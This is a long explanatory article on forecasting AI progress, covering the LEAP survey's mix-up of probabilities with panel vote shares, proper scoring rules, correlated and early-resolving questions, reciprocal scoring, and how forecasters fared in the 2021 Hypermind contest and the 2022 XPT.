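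The expected share of panelists who will say an event happened equals the event's probability if the panel would be unanimous either way. Bouchard gives the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted, where nearly all or nearly none will say yes. If answers are scored by squared error, somebody who gives an eruption a 51% chance should answer 51%, though Bouchard thought they should answer 100%. It is much harder to judge how fast AI progressed than whether a volcano erupted, so for AI the expected share can differ from the probability.

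*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the forum writer titotal, found that the report had mixed up three questions. The main text gave the chance that progress would be rapid, a footnote described the chance that panelists would choose "rapid", and the survey question was what percentage of panelists would choose it. Titotal argued that if the people who ran the survey could confuse these, many respondents probably did too. At least one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, said he had missed that the question was about a percentage of panelists. So nobody knows how many of the answers behind the 23% were probabilities rather than percentages of panelists.

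By 2 December the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" AI is closest to the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the question. He gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. Bob can still make a useful forecast of what his colleagues will say, and the institute can reward him for accuracy. titotal replied that Bob's forecast mixes his view of AI with his view of the panel. If Bob answers 50%, he may think that rapid progress has a 50% chance of happening and the panel will recognise it, or that the panel votes at random.

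It is better to ask more than one question. titotal suggests asking forecasters for the probability of each scenario, the probability that each will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that would agree with them if they turned out to be right. The first answer would show what forecasters believe about AI, although nobody could score it. The second would give the institute a definite event to score.

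Karger also thought the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't undermine the rest of the survey. The mistake matters more for takeoff, because few of the report's other questions asked about AI progress as a whole.

### Other objections to the scenarios

Each scenario combines abilities that may develop at very different rates. Suppose that in 2030 AI outperforms every freelance programmer, while household robots still need help with the dishwasher. The software fits the rapid scenario, but the robots fit the slow one. Panelists who agreed on these facts could still vote differently, because the rules don't set how much each ability counts. Such a mixed result is likely, since robotics was the weakness that panelists mentioned most consistently. One panelist who expected rapid progress in most areas made an exception for robots.

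The survey's instructions acknowledged that progress might be uneven and told respondents to choose the scenario that fitted best overall. Connacher Murphy, another of the report's authors, defended this in a reply to Bouchard, arguing that covering every combination would take far more scenarios and that respondents answer long surveys less carefully. Murphy also pointed out that LEAP has many narrower questions that outside data will settle. That is a fair defence of LEAP as a whole, but it doesn't make a split vote on this question easier to interpret.

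Bouchard's first objection was that even the slow scenario requires a lot of progress. It has robots loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030, whereas forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Anyone who expected AI to stall had no scenario that matched their view, and such an ambitious "slow" option may have raised everyone's expectations.

Murphy replied that "best matching" covers outcomes beyond both ends of the scale. If AI had stalled, slow would still be the closest match. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, added that respondents can't have found the slow scenario very demanding, because they gave it only 28%. Bouchard answered that one version of a question can't reveal how its wording affected the results. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines doing all "tasks"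 but 2116 for all "occupations". Neither side can know how large the effect is here until the institute tries the question with a lower bottom scenario. Tereick accepted that an option for progress slower than all three scenarios might have helped.

The standard may also drift before the vote. To prevent this, the descriptions refer to the salaries, novels and songs of 2025, but voters will have to remember what those were like. Panelists disagreed even about AI in 2025. Murphy reported that some thought the slow scenario had already happened, which astonished another commenter. The institute had tested a version of the survey with a section on current abilities, but left that section out of the final one to reduce the burden on panelists. The labels could also affect votes. By 2030, someone used to capable AI and disappointed that it hasn't improved more might call progress slow even if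 it matches the moderate description.

The voters may also have a stake in the result, since many of them will have made forecasts that the vote decides. One vote on a panel of 339 moves the share by only 0.3 percentage points, so hardly anyone could gain by voting dishonestly. The institute also plans to reward truthful answers using a method that compares each person's answers with other people's. But that method can't remove honest bias, because people who predicted rapid progress may be quicker to see it.

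A panel works better when it has less to decide. Another LEAP question is whether AI will substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of math problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute, an outside body, first has to report a solution. If people found it with the help of AI, five specialists then vote on whether that help was original, important and probably indispensable. The specialists might disagree, but they would be judging one known proof, whereas the scenario question requires hundreds of people to judge the whole field of AI.

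### The scenarios as assumptions

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used the same scenarios as assumptions for forecasts of the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast growth with no assumption about AI, and again for each scenario, assuming it had come true by 2030.

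They also gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match, which avoids the confusion over vote shares. The economists gave slow progress 38.6%, moderate 47.4% and rapid 14.0%. Superforecasters gave rapid 12.6%, close to the 14% vote share that LEAP's superforecasters had expected. Many of LEAP's superforecasters may have given a probability instead of a vote share, but this is weak evidence because the two surveys took place months apart and didn't have the same participants.

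The median forecasts for yearly growth were:

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029 if rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

An economy doubles in about twenty years at 3.5% annual growth and in more than thirteen at 5.3%, while Christiano's slow takeoff requires world output to double in four. So most respondents don't expect anything like an economic takeoff in the US by mid-century, even when they assume that AI will surpass the best human workers by 2030. They do expect large changes. In the rapid scenario, economists forecast that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half the fall, or roughly ten million jobs. The typical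 economist also gave growth a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 7% a year in the late 2040s.

This method can separate disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about its economic effects. Suppose two economists both expect 4% growth if AI progress is rapid and 2% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 2.6%, and they differ only because the economists disagree about how likely rapid progress is. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 20% chance and still expect 2% growth without it, but one expects it to bring 3% growth and the other 9%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.4%, and they differ only because the economists disagree about its effect on growth. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run outcomes was mostly about economic effects.

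That conclusion depends on people imagining the same world when they read "rapid". An economist who takes the robots literally will expect factories and building sites to change, while one who thinks mainly of software may expect bottlenecks in those places. They would appear to disagree about economics, but only because they had imagined different technologies. The study's detailed descriptions reduce this problem, but it is hard to remove because the descriptions bundle several abilities together.

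Forecasts that use the scenarios as assumptions also need a judge. After 2030, somebody will have to decide which scenario occurred, because only the growth forecasts for that scenario can be compared with the real economy. The same applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a LEAP survey that used progress scenarios to estimate how much rapid progress would add to the risk of catastrophe.

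### The eighth wave

LEAP's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, covered speed again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) lists a question about when a rapid scenario would arrive, but its highlights give no dates for it. They do give results for a similar question about AGI. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour.

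This question also relies on a panel vote, but asks for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 20% chance that a majority will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. It would be strange if the same panel had given the rapid scenario a 23% chance by the end of 2030. That scenario includes highly capable robots and sets a stricter limit on cost, and experts had, if anything, raised their expectations of AI's impact between the two surveys. The comparison is loose, because a scenario can be the best match without AI meeting every part of it. But the figures are easier to reconcile if the 23% is an expected share of the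 vote, which is what the survey asked for. Nearly a quarter of the panel could choose rapid in 2030 while most panelists still thought AGI was years away.

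## How are probabilities for a sudden jump scored, and what can a score prove?

Once a question has an answer, the organisers turn each forecast into a score. The IARPA contest used the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Forecasters call this the Brier score, after the author who proposed it in 1950:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. (Some writers add the same square for the event not happening, which doubles every score.) The main alternative is the logarithmic score:

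log score = ln(probability given to what actually happened)

A perfect forecast again scores 0, and worse forecasts get larger negative numbers.

### Why honesty pays

Both rules are proper, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Proper rules "encourage honest predictions, and discourage hedging", according to *The theory of proper scoring rules* in the guide to the scoringrules software library.

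For the Brier score, suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states p. Her expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Her forecast doesn't affect the first term on the right. The second is the penalty for misstating her belief, and it is zero only when p equals q. With the log score, she expects q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p equals q, so she again does best by reporting what she believes.

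Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the gap between p and o, without squaring it. A forecaster who believed a jump had an 8.6% chance would expect a penalty of 0.157 for saying so and 0.086 for saying 0%. Everyone who thought the jump less likely than not would do best to answer 0%, so the organisers would learn almost nothing about how likely people thought it was.

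The problem also appears with real data. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) compared six rules on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of weather models, and the real errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread of the five runs suggested, so a good rule should favour a wider spread. The four proper rules gave their best scores when the spread was multiplied by 1.6 to 2.4, but the two improper rules gave theirs when it was shrunk to a twentieth of its size or less, which amounts to claiming near certainty.

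### Small probabilities under the two rules

In the XPT, superforecasters gave 2.3% and domain experts 8.6% to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened. The table compares their scores with those for other probabilities:

| Probability given to an event that happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
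| 8.6% | 0.84 | −2.45 |
| 2.3% | 0.95 | −3.77 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | −∞ |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance scores only 0.02 worse than one who gave it 1%. Under the log rule, the gap is 2.30, the same as between 1% and 10%, because the probabilities differ by a factor of ten in both cases.

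The choice of scoring rule matters when organisers average scores on rare events with scores on ordinary ones. The superforecasters' Brier score on the Olympiad question was 0.12 worse than the experts'. They could make up that difference on one ordinary question by giving 64% to something that happened when the experts gave it 50%. Under the log rule, they would need more than five such questions to catch up.

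For this reason Karger and colleagues, in their 2022 report on existential risk, recommend log scoring for very unlikely events. A forecaster who gives a 0% chance to an event that then happens can recover under the Brier rule but never under the log rule. One careless 0% would therefore outweigh years of good forecasts. Organisers who use the log rule need to set a smallest allowed probability, which then determines the penalty for the worst mistakes.

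The difference between two log scores also measures the strength of the evidence. The difference between −2.45 and −3.77 is 1.32, and e^1.32 is 3.7, the same as 8.6% divided by 2.3%. This likelihood ratio means that what happened was 3.7 times as probable on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. Someone who had thought the two views equally credible should now give the experts' view a 79% chance of being the better one. Someone who had thought the superforecasters' view ten times as credible should still prefer it, by 2.7 to 1.

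If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 97.7/91.4, or 1.07, in the superforecasters' favour. About twenty non-events with the same two forecasts would be needed to cancel one event. A record on rare events therefore depends mostly on the few that happened, and one disputed resolution can reverse it.

### Splitting the Brier score

An average Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, and also depends on how hard the questions were. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate them, in a paper that *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) cites in its work on testing language models as forecasters. A standard form of the split is:

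average Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty

- calibration error = average of (p − f)²
- discrimination = average of (f − b)²
- base uncertainty = b(1 − b)

For each forecast, f is the share of events that happened among those given the same probability p. The share of all events that happened is b.

The earlier example of Ann and Ben shows what the split adds. Two of the ten events they forecast happened. Ann gave every event 20%, while Ben gave 60% to the two that happened and 40% to the other eight.

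| | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

They have the same score despite having opposite strengths. Ben's forecasts would be more useful to anyone who knew to push his probabilities further apart. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that judging people by calibration alone can penalise useful forecasting.

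Nearly everyone scores well on rare events, because there is little uncertainty to begin with. Suppose 5% of possible jumps happen. A forecaster who gives each of them a 5% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0475, and one who calls them all impossible gets 0.05. Both scores look far better than Ann's 0.16, but neither forecaster has shown any ability to tell which jumps were coming. Gneiting and Raftery point out that scores are directly comparable only if they come from exactly the same set of questions.

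One can partly correct for difficulty by comparing a forecaster with a baseline forecast:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, and one who does no better than the baseline gets 0. If the baseline is 5% for everything, the forecaster who called every jump impossible gets −0.05, a mild penalty for such a strong claim. Skill scores aren't strictly proper, though Murphy showed that the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

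### Dates and benchmark scores

Many AI questions ask for a number, such as the year of a milestone or the top score on a benchmark. Forecasters usually answer with percentiles. A 25th percentile of 60 means they see a 25% chance that the result will be below 60. Organisers can score each percentile with the quantile loss, also known as the pinball loss:

- loss = a × (x − r) if the result x is above the stated percentile r
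- loss = (1 − a) × (r − x) if it is below

Here a is the level of the percentile, so 0.25 for the 25th. To see why this score is proper, suppose a forecaster raises her 25th percentile by one point. Her penalty falls by 0.25 if the result is above it and rises by 0.75 if the result is below. These changes balance on average when the result is three times as likely to be above as below, which is what a 25th percentile means.

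Suppose two people forecast next year's top score on a benchmark. One gives 60, 70 and 80 as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the other gives 50, 70 and 90. Adding up the three losses gives:

| Result | Loss for 60, 70, 80 | Loss for 50, 70, 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5 | 10 |
| 90 | 25 | 20 |

A wider forecast scores worse than a narrower one in an ordinary year and better when there is a surprise. Which scores better overall depends on how often surprises happen, so one year of scores isn't enough to tell which forecaster was better.

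When forecasters give a full distribution, organisers can use the continuous ranked probability score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) also classes as strictly proper. For a date, it is like asking whether the milestone will arrive by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028 and so on, then adding up the Brier scores. It gives credit for being close, which a log score on the exact year doesn't. If the milestone came in 2027, a forecaster who expected 2028 could get as bad a log score as one who expected 2050.

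A simpler check is to count how often results land between a forecaster's 25th and 75th percentiles, which should happen half the time. But chance alone makes that count vary a lot. With twenty independent questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have between 6 and 14 results inside the range about 96% of the time, so 7 out of 20 would not be good evidence of overconfidence.

The direction of the misses can show bias that coverage doesn't measure. If ten of twenty results fall inside the forecaster's 50% ranges and the other ten are all above them, coverage is perfect but the forecasts were too low. There is only a 0.3% chance that a calibrated forecaster would have no results below the ranges.

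Coverage also can't show which of two forecasters is better. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 values and compared three methods of producing 95% ranges. All three covered about 95% of the values, but their average penalties under a proper scoring rule were 9.55, 16.09 and 10.64. The method with the narrowest ranges had only the second-lowest penalty, because its ranges shrank to a single point when uncertainty was greatest.

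### How little twenty questions show

Suppose a panel gives each of twenty independent jumps a 5% chance, and three of them happen, three times as many as the panel expected. This doesn't prove that the panel underestimated sudden progress, because even if 5% was right for every jump, three or more would happen 7.5% of the time.

The critic could ask for stronger evidence and blame the panel only if four or more jumps happen. If the panel's probabilities are right, that happens just 1.6% of the time. But this test misses most real errors. If the true chance of each jump was 15%, three times the panel's forecast, four or more would happen only 35% of the time, so the panel would still pass in about two cases out of three.

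Sixty independent questions would make a much better test. Rejecting the panel's forecasts only if at least seven jumps occurred would mean wrongly rejecting a correct panel 3% of the time and detecting a true rate of 15% about 82% of the time. But any AI tournament would have trouble finding sixty possible jumps that are both important and unrelated.

Likelihood ratios make better use of a small set because they don't need a pass mark. Compare the panel with a rival who gave all twenty jumps 15%:

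| Jumps that happened | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 in favour of 5% |
| 2 | 1.2 in favour of 15% |
| 3 | 4.1 in favour of 15% |
| 4 | 13.7 in favour of 15% |

Three jumps should therefore shift opinion towards the rival, but not enough to persuade someone who strongly favoured the panel at the start. In the table, a single extra jump more than triples the ratio.

### One burst of progress moves many answers

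All these figures assume that the questions are independent, but a single new model can settle many AI questions at once.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a burst of AI progress. Each of the twenty jumps has a 41% chance of happening during a burst and a 1% chance without one. Overall, each jump still has a 5% chance, so the panel's forecasts are exactly right. But there is a 74% chance that no jumps happen, compared with 36% if the questions were independent, and about a 10% chance that four or more happen, compared with 1.6%. The panel's correct forecasts will therefore usually look too high and occasionally look much too low.

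Statisticians often express the loss of information as an effective number of questions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of questions and r is the correlation between any two answers. In this example r is about 0.30, so twenty questions give as much information about the panel's average error as three independent ones would. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because a hundred would still be equivalent to only 3.2 independent ones. Karger and colleagues advise choosing early signs of a long-run risk that are each closely related to the risk but only weakly related to one another. For AI, it is hard to find signs that meet both conditions.

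Correlation between questions also distorts rankings. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone in 2023 who forecasts US politics in 2025 and thinks the presidential election is a coin toss. An honest forecaster would allow for both winners on every question. But a forecaster who picks one winner and bases every answer on that guess will score very well half the time, and so has a much better chance of finishing first. Under proper scoring, honest forecasts earn the best score on average but don't give the best chance of winning. In an AI tournament, someone who assumed a sudden jump when answering every question might finish first because of one lucky guess.

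### Early answers over-represent surprises

A question that asks whether something will happen by the end of 2035 can resolve as yes on any day until then, but it usually can't resolve as no until the deadline. Any tally of resolved questions before the deadline will therefore contain too large a share of events that happened.

Suppose organisers ask a hundred such questions at the start of 2026. Each event has a 20% chance of happening, spread evenly over the ten years, and a forecaster gives exactly 20% to each. By the end of 2027 about four events will have happened and the rest of the questions will still be open. If the organisers score only the resolved questions, she will look far too sceptical, because she gave 20% to events that all happened, even though each forecast matched the true probability.

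Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. The forecasts looked too low at every check until all the deadlines had passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved events on Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines still to come, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. The effect could be much larger in AI tournaments if more of their questions have distant deadlines.

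The bias has complicated one assessment of AI forecasts. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that 7 of 41 questions about dates had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected and five of those before the forecasters' 25th percentile. The author recognised that early events were the ones most likely to have resolved, so this is weaker evidence that people underestimated AI than it seems. A fairer test also includes the open questions. Forecasters had given four of the 41 a 25–50% chance of resolving by then, and one of those four had resolved, roughly as they predicted.

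Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if the event has already happened. Metaculus adjusts for this bias in its public track record. The remedy throws away data, and for AI it may mean ignoring the most striking events for years, until their deadlines pass. Collecting a probability for each year from the start is better. If the forecaster in the example had said 2% a year, organisers could check at the end of 2027 whether about 4% of the events had happened, without waiting until 2035.

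The same asymmetry can give away answers when researchers test language models on old questions. A question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can be graded in 2025 only if the answer is yes, so including it in a test that year reveals the answer. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and 10% in another had this flaw.

Early resolution can also change what people forecast. Forecasters who care more about their score next year than their score in 2035 have a reason to overstate the chance of an early event, because a high probability earns them a good score soon if the event happens. Lehmann notes that organisers can't easily remove this bias afterwards, since it affects the forecasts themselves.

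### Forecasts that may never pay

A correct forecast of fast takeoff, by contrast, might never be rewarded. If Yudkowsky is right that takeoff would kill everyone, nobody will be left to score the forecast. Even in a milder case, the tournament might have closed, or its prize might be worthless.

Suppose a forecaster gives fast takeoff a probability q, and thinks there is a chance s that she will receive her score if it happens. She is sure to receive it otherwise. Under either the Brier or the log rule, the answer with the best expected score is:

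q × s / (q × s + 1 − q)

If she believes that fast takeoff has a 20% chance and that s is one half, she gets the best expected score by saying 11%. If she expects never to receive a score after a fast takeoff, she does best by saying 0%. The rule normally rewards honesty, but here it rewards her for understating the probability of the event the organisers most want to know about. Many forecasters probably answer honestly anyway, for reasons other than the scoring rule.

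Distant deadlines weaken the incentive even when payment is certain. Karger and colleagues cite Tetlock's 2005 research, which found that accuracy fell fastest when experts committed to one big theory made five-year forecasts in their own fields. He thought this happened because delayed feedback made them feel less accountable.

### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a remedy that gives forecasters a score immediately. Organisers would divide people with strong forecasting records into two groups that can't communicate, ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast, and pay those who come closest. Unlike the LEAP vote on takeoff scenarios, this doesn't require anyone to judge what happened, so it also works for events decades away.

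The method relies on an argument from game theory. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and report its best estimates, their own best estimate of the truth is also their best guess at the other group's answer. But other strategies can succeed too. Suppose three people win a prize if their estimates of how many people will die in pandemics over the next century agree. They could all do serious modelling, or they could all say zero. The proposal avoids the second outcome by assuming that at least one person will always do the work, that the others know this, and that everyone who does the work will expect the others to reach the same answer.

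The main experiment, in June 2021, had 1,284 online participants predict ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. The researchers told one random group (the accuracy group) that they would reward accuracy, and another (the reciprocal group) that they would reward closeness to a panel of superforecasters' predictions. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. On a standardised error measure where lower is better, the typical scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. Rewarding closeness to the superforecasters therefore produced forecasts about as accurate as rewarding accuracy directly.

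The reciprocal group did slightly worse on a second measure, at −0.51 against −0.61. This difference is hard to interpret because the measure adds up the squared distance from each of five percentiles to the result. Gneiting and Raftery show that a rule of this type is improper, since forecasters do best by giving the same number for every percentile. The measure therefore penalises wide ranges even when they are justified, and the reciprocal group's typical ranges were wider on eight of the ten questions and equal on the other two.

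A second study tested the method on questions that nobody could fully resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many US deaths from COVID-19 each of thirteen policies would prevent. Their rankings of the policies for 2020 were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, both teams were far too low in their forecasts of total deaths, which could be checked. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the real figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but the country had passed 316,000 by the end of September.

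The method's main weakness is that it rewards forecasters for matching the other group, even when they believe something else. Karger and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 report that agreement between groups may only reflect "shared misconceptions". If someone believes that a jump has an 8.6% chance but knows the other group will say 2.3%, she gets the best score by saying 2.3%. If the jump then happens, her own, better estimate will not be in the record. In a survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of nineteen participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs, though the difference was usually small.

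Private knowledge creates a similar problem. The 2021 study argues that large teams solve it, because if each of fifty people has a 10% chance of finding some obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. That works for a fact in a foreign-language article, but it wouldn't work for an unreleased AI model, which outsiders can't find. An employee who had seen the model would have to ignore what they knew to match the other group.

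Karger and colleagues therefore propose reciprocal scoring as a supplement to real outcomes. Forecasters would answer each long-range question twice, once about the world and once about the other group's forecast. Over the following years, the organisers could check whether people who predicted the other group's forecasts well also predicted events well. The 2021 experiment showed similar accuracy over a few weeks, but a takeoff forecast may have to hold for decades, and nobody knows how quickly the link weakens over that time.

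## How did the contests of 2021 and 2022 turn out?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest on AI progress from the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two benchmarks tested vision. In Something Something v2, models identify actions in short videos, and in adversarial CIFAR-10 they classify pictures that someone has altered slightly to fool them. The table gives the central forecasts for June 2022 and the results:

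| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The best MATH score at the start of the contest was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Even that pace seemed fast to Steinhardt, who wrote that a model solving more than half the problems would leave him "pretty impressed". A model solved more than half within a year. By 2025 the best models scored about 97% on a 500-problem version of the test.

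The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If such ranges are well calibrated and the results are independent, two or more of four results will fall outside them only about 5% of the time. But both benchmarks test language models, so a single good year for language models could explain both misses.

The size of the MATH miss also depended on luck. Google's model Minerva came out on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline, and set the record of 50.3%. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

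### Were the forecasters at fault?

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters hadn't tried hard or weren't good enough. The prize for each benchmark was $5,000 over four years, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter.

But better conditions don't seem to have helped much. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with software that didn't have that limit. Minerva's 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast. Eli Lifland, who took part in the Hypermind contest, later said that his MATH forecast would very probably have been too low even if he could have entered any distribution, but he thought the limit might have made the difference on MMLU.

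Forecasters had some reason to allow for a large rise. Researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, and scores on a new benchmark often improve quickly once people start working on it. A commenter on Steinhardt's results gave the example of LAMBADA, an older language test whose best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

Steinhardt first concluded that most AI researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters. He based this on his own surprise and what colleagues had told him, and had no recorded forecasts from researchers to check it against. A year later, he reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). By then he had published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Metaculus forecasters did about as well.

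Hypermind's forecasters did worse than Steinhardt, although they had a month longer and could have read his reasoning. They did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was far above their range. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, and Steinhardt pointed out that combining two existing models should already give 74.2%.

Steinhardt suggested two reasons why experts now looked better. Experts who choose to publish forecasts may be the ones most likely to be right, and people think harder about a number they have to write down than about a casual remark. So what AI researchers say in conversation is a poor guide to how well they can forecast.

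Soon after the 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3% on MATH. That score wouldn't have counted even if it had come earlier, because the contest's rules didn't allow calculators. A forecaster who correctly predicted how good AI would be at these problems could still have lost points by overlooking that rule.

### How the XPT worked

The XPT, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was much larger and covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. It had 169 participants, but the institute's pages give different counts of experts and superforecasters. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The original report counts 80 experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. Those figures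 do add up to 80, so the tournament probably had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, and the other page has the two numbers swapped.

The tournament had four stages. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants first forecast alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated and forecast again. In the last stage, participants could also read another mixed group's arguments before giving their final answers. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

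The organisers rewarded accuracy, and according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, they also paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and predicted other participants' forecasts well. Rewarding people for predicting others' forecasts was a form of the reciprocal scoring that Karger and colleagues had proposed in 2021.

Participants debated 59 questions. Many of these asked about several dates, which is presumably why the institute now counts 172. By mid-2025, 38 of them had answers.

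### The four AI results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts), and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. For the three benchmarks, this is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one.

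| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure / superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated the speed of progress. The experts' figures are not very alarming on their own, since a well-calibrated forecaster will see a quarter of results land in the top quarter of their forecasts. The superforecasters did worse, with all four results landing in roughly the top fifth of their forecasts. If those forecasts were right and the results were independent, that would happen about once in 600 times.

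The four results were not independent, though, because they all depended on how fast language models improved. If a single surprise about language models explains all four, the superforecasters had only one result in the top fifth of their forecast distribution, which happens to well-calibrated forecasters about one time in five. The truth is somewhere between full independence and a single surprise. The same problem affects the comparison between the groups. Multiplying the four ratios in the table favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but if the four results amount to one surprise, the evidence is only about 2 or 4 to 1.

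For the Olympiad question, forecasters were asked for the year in which an AI would win gold, so it has an answer today only because the event came early. Including it therefore biases the list, for the reasons Lehmann gives. The experts still lead without it, averaging 30.0% on the three benchmarks compared with 12.2% for superforecasters.

Some of that lead may have come from knowing the news. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%. Minerva had just scored 50%, so they were giving a 95% chance that the score would rise by five points or less in two years. Steinhardt thinks they had missed Minerva, which came out close to the first deadline, and that some experts may have done better because they had heard about it. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts substantially. A participant in both the XPT and the Hypermind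 contest wrote that he skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. On a question like that, a well-connected expert can beat an excellent forecaster without having better judgment.

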